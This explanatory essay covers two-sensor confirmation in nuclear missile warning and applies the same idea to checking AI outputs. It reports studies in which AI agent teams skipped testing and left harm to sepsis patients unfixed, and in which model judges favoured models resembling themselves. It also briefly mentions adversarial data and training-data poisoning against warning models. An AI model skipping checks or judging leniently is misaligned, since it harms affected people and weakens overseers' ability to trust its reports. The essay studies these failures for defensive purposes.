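A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere emits X-rays and gamma rays. As Postol explains, the X-rays knock electrons loose from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and the electrons absorb radar signals. The absorption decreases roughly with the square of the radio frequency, so it affects early-warning radars, which use fairly low frequencies, more than the higher-frequency radars that guide interceptors. A beam four degrees above the horizon crosses this layer about 600 kilometres from the radar. An explosion at that distance could hide everything behind it without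 damaging the radar.

Russian officers reportedly feared such a blinding shot in 1995. Via Satellite (2006) reported Postol's warning that they would have to consider the same possibility whenever a submarine fired a conventionally armed long-range missile in view of their radars. But an attacker can't black out a radar this way without setting off a nuclear explosion, and American satellites carry sensors for that. The explosion would hide the missiles but reveal the attack through a third physical effect. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction required officers to assess every detonation separately, including those in space.

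Satellites can be attacked in less obvious ways. *Enhanced Space-Based Missile Tracking* (Stone, 2022) lists Chinese and Russian weapons that could jam a satellite's radio links, burn out its electronics with microwaves or destroy it with a missile. It also lists a Russian airborne laser, reportedly in development, for use against warning sensors. Jamming may look like an ordinary fault, and faults do happen. According to Hayes, two burst water pipes caused serious outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011. A river flood covered much of its base in 2019.

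### Two infrared satellites are still one kind of sensor

A single satellite measures the direction of a hot spot but not its distance, so the missile could be anywhere along a line through the atmosphere. If the satellite views a missile 50 kilometres up at an angle of 60 degrees from the vertical, a computer that assumed the flame was on the ground would place it 50 × tan 60°, or about 87 kilometres, too far away. In practice the computer assumes a typical climb for the type of missile, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption. A second satellite viewing from another angle provides stereo coverage. It supplies a second line, and the missile must be where the two lines cross. Repeated crossings give its height, speed and heading.

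Stereo coverage also prevents some false alarms, since a glint off a cloud usually reaches only one of the two satellites. But a large fire or a research rocket is bright from every side, though a radar would reject the fire. The two satellites also share software and a ground station. Hayes notes that two American control sites may run at once, but only one can be in charge. In the common-cause formula, β is close to zero for a glint and close to one for a fire or a fault in the shared processing.

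### New American satellites

The United States is moving from a few large warning satellites in high orbits to many smaller ones. According to *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* (Albon, 2024), the Space Force will retire the older type over time and rely entirely on the new network, but it is also buying five large replacements to cover the transition.

The Space Development Agency is responsible for low orbit, up to about 1,900 kilometres, and plans to launch hundreds of satellites. It had eight missile-tracking satellites in orbit by July 2024. Space Launch Delta 30's *Space Development Agency Completes Successful Launch of First Tranche 1 Satellites* describes the launch of the first 21 satellites of the next batch, which carry data links instead of sensors. Stone writes that this batch will also include 28 satellites with infrared sensors.

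The medium-orbit network, between low orbit and the geosynchronous satellites, is at an earlier stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2025 that its first launch had slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027 because a key component was unproven. The first group will have 12 satellites. BAE Systems completed the detailed design of 10 more in 2026, and Space Systems Command expects assembly to begin in 2027 (*USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*). Kratos, the contractor for the ground system, had finished only its requirements review by November 2026, according to Singsit's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (2026). Space Systems Command's *Resilient MWT Program Overview* puts the first ground-enabled service in 2028 or later and full operation in 2031 or later.

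These satellites should follow dimmer targets and give stereo views over much more of the Earth, and an attacker would have to destroy many of them to open a gap. But they all detect heat, so none would detect a second physical effect where ground radars have no coverage. Over-the-horizon radar, which the Air Force used to detect ICBMs until 1974, or radar aircraft could do that, though over-the-horizon radar depends on the upper atmosphere, which a nuclear explosion disturbs.

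The new network could even make the two channels less independent. The existing satellites are hardened against nuclear radiation. But Albon reports that Colonel Rob Davis, who oversees the Space Force's purchases of space sensors, acknowledged that the service had so far put tracking ahead of hardening for the new ones, partly because of the cost. A single nuclear explosion at high altitude might black out the radars and also damage unprotected satellites in low orbit. The Space Force was studying the problem in 2024, and the study may change later batches.

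### When one channel is down

Officers who have lost their radar coverage, and then receive a satellite report, can wait, accept the single report, or wait for nuclear explosions.

If the radar will soon be back, or another station will come into range, waiting delays the decision by only minutes. Otherwise no second report can arrive, and accepting the satellite report alone means relying on the odds that the attack is real, which depend heavily on politics. With the illustrative figures used earlier, an attack would be 100 times less likely than a false alarm on a quiet day, but 10 times more likely in a crisis.

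A lost sensor is also evidence in itself, which makes this harder. Suppose a radar is out of service 1 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, and an attacker would disable it first in half of all attacks. Its silence is then

0.5 / 0.01 = 50

times likelier during an attack than at other times. Combined with the satellite report on a quiet day, it would raise the odds from 1 to 100 to 1 to 2, although the radar had detected nothing. If the officers know that a burst pipe shut the radar down, the factor drops back to one. The 2011 instruction required the stations that warn troops abroad to report the cause of any outage longer than two minutes, with an estimated time of return. The rules for losing both main control stations are among the passages that Strategic Command blacked out.

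Waiting for explosions is the most reliable way to confirm an attack, but a country that waits will lose some of its missiles, as Soviet planners accepted. Waiting is easier for the United States, which keeps much of its force in submarines at sea. It also requires that leaders, or someone with their authority, survive the first explosions.

### Whether to drop the check or the hurry

Strategic Air Command (SAC) made the most direct case against waiting. A 1968 SAC history, excerpted by the National Security Archive, suggests that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the ICBM fields and keep the ICBMs from launching. The Congressional Research Service (1981) still included launch on warning among nine proposals for dealing with the vulnerability of American ICBMs. Most of the others, such as moving missiles between shelters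 or putting them on aircraft, aimed to make the missiles harder to destroy so that there would be less need to launch them quickly.

The Mitchell Institute agrees that the existing sensors give too little warning of gliders, but it recommends more and better satellites. Chambers and colleagues defend the option of a prompt launch but do not call for dropping the second check.

Falcone and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the need for speed should be removed, and propose a delayed order that officers could cancel. Dvorkin also holds this view and wants both countries to give up launch on warning. Gronlund and Wright would limit the weapons by banning tests of submarine missiles on low trajectories and cutting the number of such missiles.

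The timings support this second group. Dropping the radar check gains at most two and a half minutes against a missile from a nearby submarine, and about 20 minutes against gliders, which are the strongest case for relying on satellites alone. But an attack large enough to destroy hundreds of silos would almost certainly include ICBMs, which radar could confirm in the usual way. An attack with only gliders or cruise missiles would be smaller and would leave the United States with its submarines and many of its silos, so it would have no reason to fire within minutes.

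The hardest case is a small, fast strike on Washington that kills the president before the main attack arrives. Launching the ICBMs on one sensor's report would be dangerous, because a false alarm of such a strike would look the same. A delayed launch order fits better, since a president could give it on the satellite report alone and officers could still cancel it. This plan would work only if the line carrying the cancellation survived.

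## Merging sensor data with machine learning

When radar reports late or not at all, a warning centre could have a computer merge whatever data it has into a single estimate. This data fusion can detect an attack that no single sensor shows clearly. It can also rely on one sensor's evidence to declare an attack, which is the mistake that dual phenomenology guards against.

### One total or two tests

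Data fusion adds up the evidence from all the sensors and compares the total with one threshold. Dual phenomenology instead applies a concurrence rule to heat and radar sensors, testing each sensor separately and confirming an attack only if every sensor passes.

Give each sensor a score that is positive when its data favour an attack and negative when they count against one. Suppose the satellite scores +12 and the radar, which has found nothing, scores −2. The total is

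12 + (−2) = 10

A fused system with a threshold of 8 declares an attack, but a system that requires each sensor to score at least 3 does not, because the radar scored below 3.

If each point doubles the odds of an attack, the scores have an exact meaning, and adding them applies Bayes' rule. A score of +12 means that the satellite's data are 4,096 times more likely during an attack than without one. A score of −2 means that the radar's data are a quarter as likely during an attack as without one, which would be the case if a radar that misses one attack in four detects nothing. Together, the two scores multiply the odds by 1,024. If the odds in a crisis were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, an attack is now about as likely as a false alarm. On a quiet day, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, a false alarm is still about 1,000 times more likely than an attack. Engineers who fix the threshold in advance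 are therefore also making a political judgement about how likely an attack is.

| Situation | Satellite | Radar | Total | Fused threshold of 8 | At least 3 from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong satellite report, radar finds nothing | +12 | −2 | 10 | Attack | Not confirmed |
| Real missile, noisy radar | +8 | +1 | 9 | Attack | Not confirmed |
| Radar out of service | +9 | 0 | 9 | Attack | Not confirmed |
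| Modest reports from both | +4 | +3 | 7 | No attack | Confirmed |
| Strong reports from both | +9 | +7 | 16 | Attack | Confirmed |

Fusion handles a noisy sensor better than a concurrence rule does. Noisy data cannot shift the odds much, so they add scores near zero to the total. Under a concurrence rule, the same sensor can block confirmation. If a noisy radar reaches 3 points in only 60 per cent of attacks, the rule confirms at most 60 per cent of them, however good the satellite is. Fusion also keeps working when a sensor is missing, because that sensor adds nothing to the total.

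If the scores are right and the sensors' errors are independent, no other way of combining the data detects more attacks for the same number of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Fusion is therefore the natural choice for tracking a missile, guiding an interceptor, or warning troops who only need to take cover.

The lemma no longer helps if a score is badly wrong. If engineers never thought of sunlight on high cloud, their system could give it +12, and a radar that found nothing would subtract too little to correct the mistake. Timing makes this worse, because an empty radar screen is worth zero points until a missile has had time to rise above the horizon. A fused system can therefore cross its threshold on the satellite's data alone, whereas a concurrence rule makes the warning centre wait for the radar.

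Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed describes a network that sends each sensor report over a fast path and a slower, more survivable one. The receiving centre must then delete the duplicate. Otherwise, a satellite score of +6 would become +12 in the fused total. The two copies could not satisfy a concurrence rule, because both would come from the satellite.

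### China's approach

China has both kinds of sensor, but Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom judge in an April 2026 study for the Jamestown Foundation that it probably does not apply dual phenomenology. They examined China's "early warning counterstrike" posture, under which it would fire back after detecting an attack but before the warheads explode.

Much of the evidence concerns speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American analysts. More recently, the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

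Researchers linked to the missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, have tried to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic by merging data from several sensors. Other military authors have used AI models that combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one classification. Richter and Tom point out that merging sensor data does not rule out a concurrence rule. But a merged result can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor, and officers short of time may accept it instead of waiting for two separate assessments.

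Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, and researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites. However, the remedies they propose are mostly technical, such as combining several scans before reporting a target. Richter and Tom found no specific proposals for political or procedural safeguards that might slow a response.

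Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a nuclear power fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automation. A preference for technical remedies in China would fit this argument, because China's arsenal was small for decades and its planners have long worried that a first strike could destroy it.

Richter and Tom caution that China's secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence whether the rule exists. They name three signs that would point towards it:

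1. Evidence that fused results only advise officers and do not form the basis for using nuclear weapons.
2. Separate assessments for each kind of sensor, including separate AI algorithms.
3. More discussion by political leaders of the risk of false alarms in strategic warning.

They found few such signs in Chinese journals and discussions. Their caution is justified, because technical papers show what researchers want to build more clearly than how officers would confirm an attack. Some of the fusion research may be meant for missile defence, where a quick answer is worth more false alarms. The United States also merges sensor data. NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). An outsider who knew only about Pathfinder might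 wrongly conclude that the United States had given up dual phenomenology.

### What machine learning could improve

A fixed formula can fuse sensor data by adding up scores, without machine learning. With machine learning, engineers train a model on recorded data to produce the scores or to go straight from the sensor data to a verdict. Mishra and Reiner write that missile warning still relies on rule-based programs, which identify a launch and its path and pass the result to human operators for checking. Officials want to go further, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to enter the nuclear command system first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

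The strongest argument for machine learning is that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which moving a threshold cannot do. A trained model could draw more information from the same data, such as how a hot spot brightens, flickers and changes between wavelengths, and use it to distinguish a rocket from a glint that an older program would have reported.

The second benefit is more time to decide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the argument that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders longer to consider a response. A model could help officers resolve an alarm faster, though it could not bring a missile above a radar's horizon any sooner. In the crisis formula that Barrett and colleagues used, halving the average of 3.5 minutes needed to resolve an alarm would cut the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from about 4 in 10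 to about 1 in 6 for an apparent submarine-launched attack, and from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 90,000 for an apparent ICBM attack. The formula rests on an untested assumption about how resolution times vary, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that scholars who fear AI will lead to a loss of direct human involvement in nuclear command often also expect better early warning to be stabilising.

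### What it could make worse

A model learns from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Satellites detect many test flights, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, so a model can learn to recognise a burning rocket. Training a model to recognise an attack is much harder, because engineers would have to use simulations, which contain only what their designers thought of. Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data among the limits on such systems.

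The same shortage of data limits testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 independent harmless events without a mistake. Collecting that many would take about 210 years at the rate NORAD recorded possible threats from 1977 to 1983. Modern sensors record more events, but most are routine, so engineers learn little from them about the unusual ones.

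Trained models can also fail in ways that a hostile government might exploit. Horowitz and colleagues describe attacks in which specially made data cause a neural network to misidentify something with high confidence, and others in which someone corrupts the training data. In 2019 they judged that these weaknesses made such tools unfit to work without human control in nuclear operations. AI has improved greatly since then, but in 2025 Mishra and Reiner still listed reliable resistance to deliberate deception as a difficult problem.

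A single model that reads both the infrared and the radar data is a potential source of common-cause failure, like NORAD's faulty computer in June 1980. If the model misread both channels in 1 of every 1,000 alarms, then at 78 alarms a year it would produce a false double report about once every 13 years. With two independent sensors, false alarms would overlap by chance about once in 340 years.

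Officers may also trust the verdict too much. Horowitz and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's judgement replace one's own, and warn that poorly designed automation can make a warning system harder for users to understand. If the officers who dismissed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had seen only a fused verdict, they would have had nothing to compare it with, and agreeing with it would have added no evidence.

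A neural network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still produce no explanation that an officer could check within two minutes. Choosing deterministic systems, which Mishra and Reiner recommend for nuclear command, therefore does not solve this problem by itself.

### What governments have promised

American and Chinese leaders have both said that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Their statements differ in how much of the process they cover.

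The American commitment is the broader one. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner quote this statement and contrast it with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly. Because the promise includes "informing", it should cover the warning centre. But it does not require officers to see separate evidence from each sensor, so an officer who approves one fused verdict might satisfy it. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes Air Force and Space Force officials who want AI to speed up decisions and who accept humans "on the loop", supervising a process instead of approving each step.

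In September 2024, a summit in Seoul attended by nearly 100 countries adopted a non-binding declaration that called for human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Their narrower statement covers that decision but not the warning on which a leader would base it.

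After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government's account of the talks said that "AI must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Lonergan notes that such measures lack enforcement and verification, and treats them as a way to build confidence, not as arms control.

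The latest statement came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", but Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his choice of word may not mean much. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily reject the idea of an AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have made no formal commitment against one.

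Governments may have a reason to keep the option of automating nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in which British members of Parliament and two samples of the public read different versions of a Russian threat to NATO during an imagined invasion of Estonia. All three studies gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective when a machine would carry it out. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation more likely to cause accidental nuclear use. The experiments concern launch rather than warning, but an automatic launch would make any error in the warning system far more dangerous, since no leader could stop it.

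### Separate models and separate verdicts

A warning centre can use machine learning without giving up the second check. Richter and Tom point towards such a design with their second sign, a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor. It could work as follows:

1. One model reads only infrared data, and another reads only radar data. Different teams build them, train them on different data and run them on different computers.
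2. Each model records its verdict before it receives the other's. It can report a launch, no launch, or that it cannot tell. The third answer prevents officers from mistaking a blind radar for one that has looked and found nothing.
3. A fused estimate runs alongside the two verdicts. It helps officers to track the missile, predict its impact and notice weak signals, but it cannot confirm an attack.
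4. Officers can open the infrared picture and the radar measurements directly, over lines that bypass both models.

The fourth step restores the direct view of sensor data that helped officers in 1980 and 1983. Officers need practice for this, because raw data are of little use to people who have never learned to read them. Hayes suggests that Strategic Command's "walkers" are officers who go from console to console, reconcile what they see and spot discrepancies. He sees AI support systems as taking on more of this work. An AI system could do it faster, provided the separate consoles remain for people to check.

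Engineers could also limit how much any one sensor adds to the fused total. A satellite score of +12 is correct only if the same data would appear without an attack at most about 1 time in 4,000. If an unknown fault could produce the data 1 time in 64, the score should be no higher than +6. With each sensor capped at 6 points and the threshold still at 8, the total in the first example is 6 − 2 = 4, so the system would not declare an attack. It could declare one only if the radar added at least 2 points. This is a softer form of the concurrence rule, and it suits a noisy radar better than a minimum of 3 points.

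Two models can still share errors. If both teams train on the same simulated attacks, both models may learn the same inaccuracies from the simulation. Engineers can check for this by running both models on the same recorded events and counting how often they fail together, though finding no shared failures would not prove that such failures are rare enough.

The satellite's report also directs the radar to one patch of sky, where it can detect fainter objects by concentrating its beam. But if the radar's model lowers its threshold whenever the satellite reports a launch, a false satellite report makes a false radar report more likely, and the two are no longer independent. The satellite's report can safely steer the beam as long as the radar's model applies the same threshold it would use without that report.

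## Two-source checks on the output of AI models

Someone who relies on an AI model's answer has a smaller version of the warning officer's problem. The answer may be wrong, and a second opinion helps only if it does not go wrong for the same reason. Software engineers faced this problem decades before there were language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code.

### Programs that failed together

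In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the output that most versions agree on is accepted. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with students at two American universities.

The students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company and resembled missile warning. Each program read simulated radar echoes, tested them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared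 their results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times as often, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

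About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

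Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had examined only whether versions fail independently and had never claimed that the method was useless. They recommended that software engineers, as hardware designers do, look for ways in which copies could fail together and change the design, instead of trusting separate teams to differ by luck.

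In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test programs on their own. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

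Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Much of this gain came from faultless programs outvoting a faulty one. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and a group with two of them cannot fail, 10,296 of the perfect groups would have been perfect even if the faulty programs had all shared the same faults. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed the errors that only one program made and left the shared ones.

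Two programs can be written differently and still fail on the same inputs, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures differences in code and shared failures separately.

### What a checker's agreement is worth

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and a second model with the same error rate answers the same questions. An answer goes unchallenged when the two agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

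0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

of the questions. At most 1 per cent of the answers are then wrong and unchallenged, and fewer if the two models make different mistakes. If the second model instead repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors, the figure is

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

or 6 per cent. The checker is as accurate as before, but it now has a large β, the shared fraction in the common-cause formula. The table assumes that whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

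| Share of the first model's errors that the checker repeats | Wrong and unchallenged | In dispute | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 6% | 8% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The independent checker produces more than twice as many disputes as the one that repeats 60 per cent of the errors, and somebody has to settle each dispute. Two models that rarely disagree may therefore be very accurate or may make many of the same errors, and the rate of disagreement alone is not enough to tell which.

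### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the stored answers of 349 models to one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On the first set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second set, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice.

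That 60 per cent is not the 60 per cent of the worked example, because it covers only questions on which both models were wrong. The share of errors that a checker repeats also depends on how often it is wrong when the first model is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 current models on a mix of standard tests. For two models that each err 10 per cent of the time, this makes the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong

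0.10 + 0.46 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51

Multiplying by the 60 per cent chance of an identical mistake gives about 0.31, so the checker would repeat nearly a third of the errors. About 3 per cent of all answers would be wrong and unchallenged, three times the figure for independent models. This estimate is rough because the two inputs come from different tests and different models.

The share of matching errors can be higher in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

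Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more. Accurate models made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Using a checker from another company therefore helps less than one might expect, and it helps least among the best models.

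Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. In the worked example with four answer options, independent models would agree on about 81.3 per cent of the questions. The checker that repeats 60 per cent of the errors agrees on 92 per cent, so κ is about 0.57. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

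Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a small model of its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41 per cent against 51). The study shows only a correlation, and its models are now old, but Chen's results on models from 2026 point the same way.

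Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent, so measuring models two at a time understates how often a whole group fails. Neither a vote among the 67 nor any method of choosing one model's answer could be right on more than 94.8 per cent of the problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3 and 8 per cent.

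Adding more models brings little for the same reason. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ for rough numerical estimates and found 0.59 between different small models. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.59, or 1.7. For repeated estimates from a single model ρ was 0.91, which makes 30 of them worth 1.1.

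### A check that nobody carries out

All these figures assume that the second model does the checking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents check less when they work in a team. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

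With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a test of one agent or one task does not predict how a team will behave.

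To find the reason, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. Teams less often ran the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the recommender. The model that read the records came from the same company as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

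Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In American warning centres, too, a named duty officer had to compare the sensor data with NORAD's data before alerting the bomber crews.

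The arithmetic shows how much a skipped check costs. If an independent checker with a 10 per cent error rate looks at only half the answers, the share that is wrong and unchallenged is

0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

or 5.5 per cent, nearly as bad as a diligent checker that repeats 60 per cent of the errors.

### Checks ranked by difference in kind

Dual phenomenology requires a second source that responds to a different physical effect. The nearest equivalent for an AI model's answer is a check that reaches its result by a different method. The table orders the common checks from most to least similar.

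| Check | What it shares with the first answer | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model asked again | Nearly everything | Slips that vary from one attempt to the next | Anything the model gets wrong every time |
| Another model | Much of the training text, and the wording of the question | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors common to most models |
| Another model with other data | The wording of the question | Errors that come from a missing or false source | Misreadings of the question |
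| A test run | The tester's understanding of the task | Programs that break on the tested cases | Cases that nobody tested |
| A measurement in the world | The choice of what to measure | False claims about the world, whatever their cause | Claims that nobody can measure |
| A formal proof checker | The formal statement to be proved | Any gap in the reasoning | A statement that does not mean what people intended |

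Asking the same model again is a weak check, but it can still help because the second question can differ from the first. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave smaller models several narrow checking tasks instead of one general one, which raised their accuracy in judging proofs by up to 9.1 per cent. The checking method also matters. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that breaks a solution into explicit steps with two that judge it as a whole. At least one of the three methods erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of these. This is encouraging, but the number of problems is small.

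A second model is most useful as a check when it has evidence that the first did not. A model that answers a legal question from memory differs more from one that reads the statute than from another that also answers from memory, even one from a different company. The model that reads the statute and the one that doesn't may still both misread the question or overlook the same case, as some of the students did with the three points on a line.

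A test run doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, since the program either produces the required output or does not. But tests cover only a few cases. A program that fails once in 1,000 cases has an 82 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, which is how the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment got through testing. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. In the sepsis task, the useful test ran the whole program on patient records that no agent had written.

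A measurement is the check most like the radar. If a model predicts an alloy's melting point, a test with a furnace and a thermometer can show that the prediction is wrong, and the model's training cannot affect the thermometer. The instrument may have faults, but there is no reason to expect them to coincide with the model's.

Formal proof comes last in the table because it differs most from a model's opinion, but it applies to far fewer questions than measurement does. It covers mathematics and the properties of software and hardware that engineers can state mathematically.

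### A proof that a computer checked

A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a widely used programming language for writing such proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof passed a check in Lean. Four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case that summer then read the proof.

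The conjecture concerns polynomials in a string of bits, each 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. In PSI's example,

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the third bit's is only 0.01. Let d be the degree of the polynomial and v its variance, a measure of how much the value varies. The conjecture says that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. It follows that, on yes-or-no questions about most random data, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

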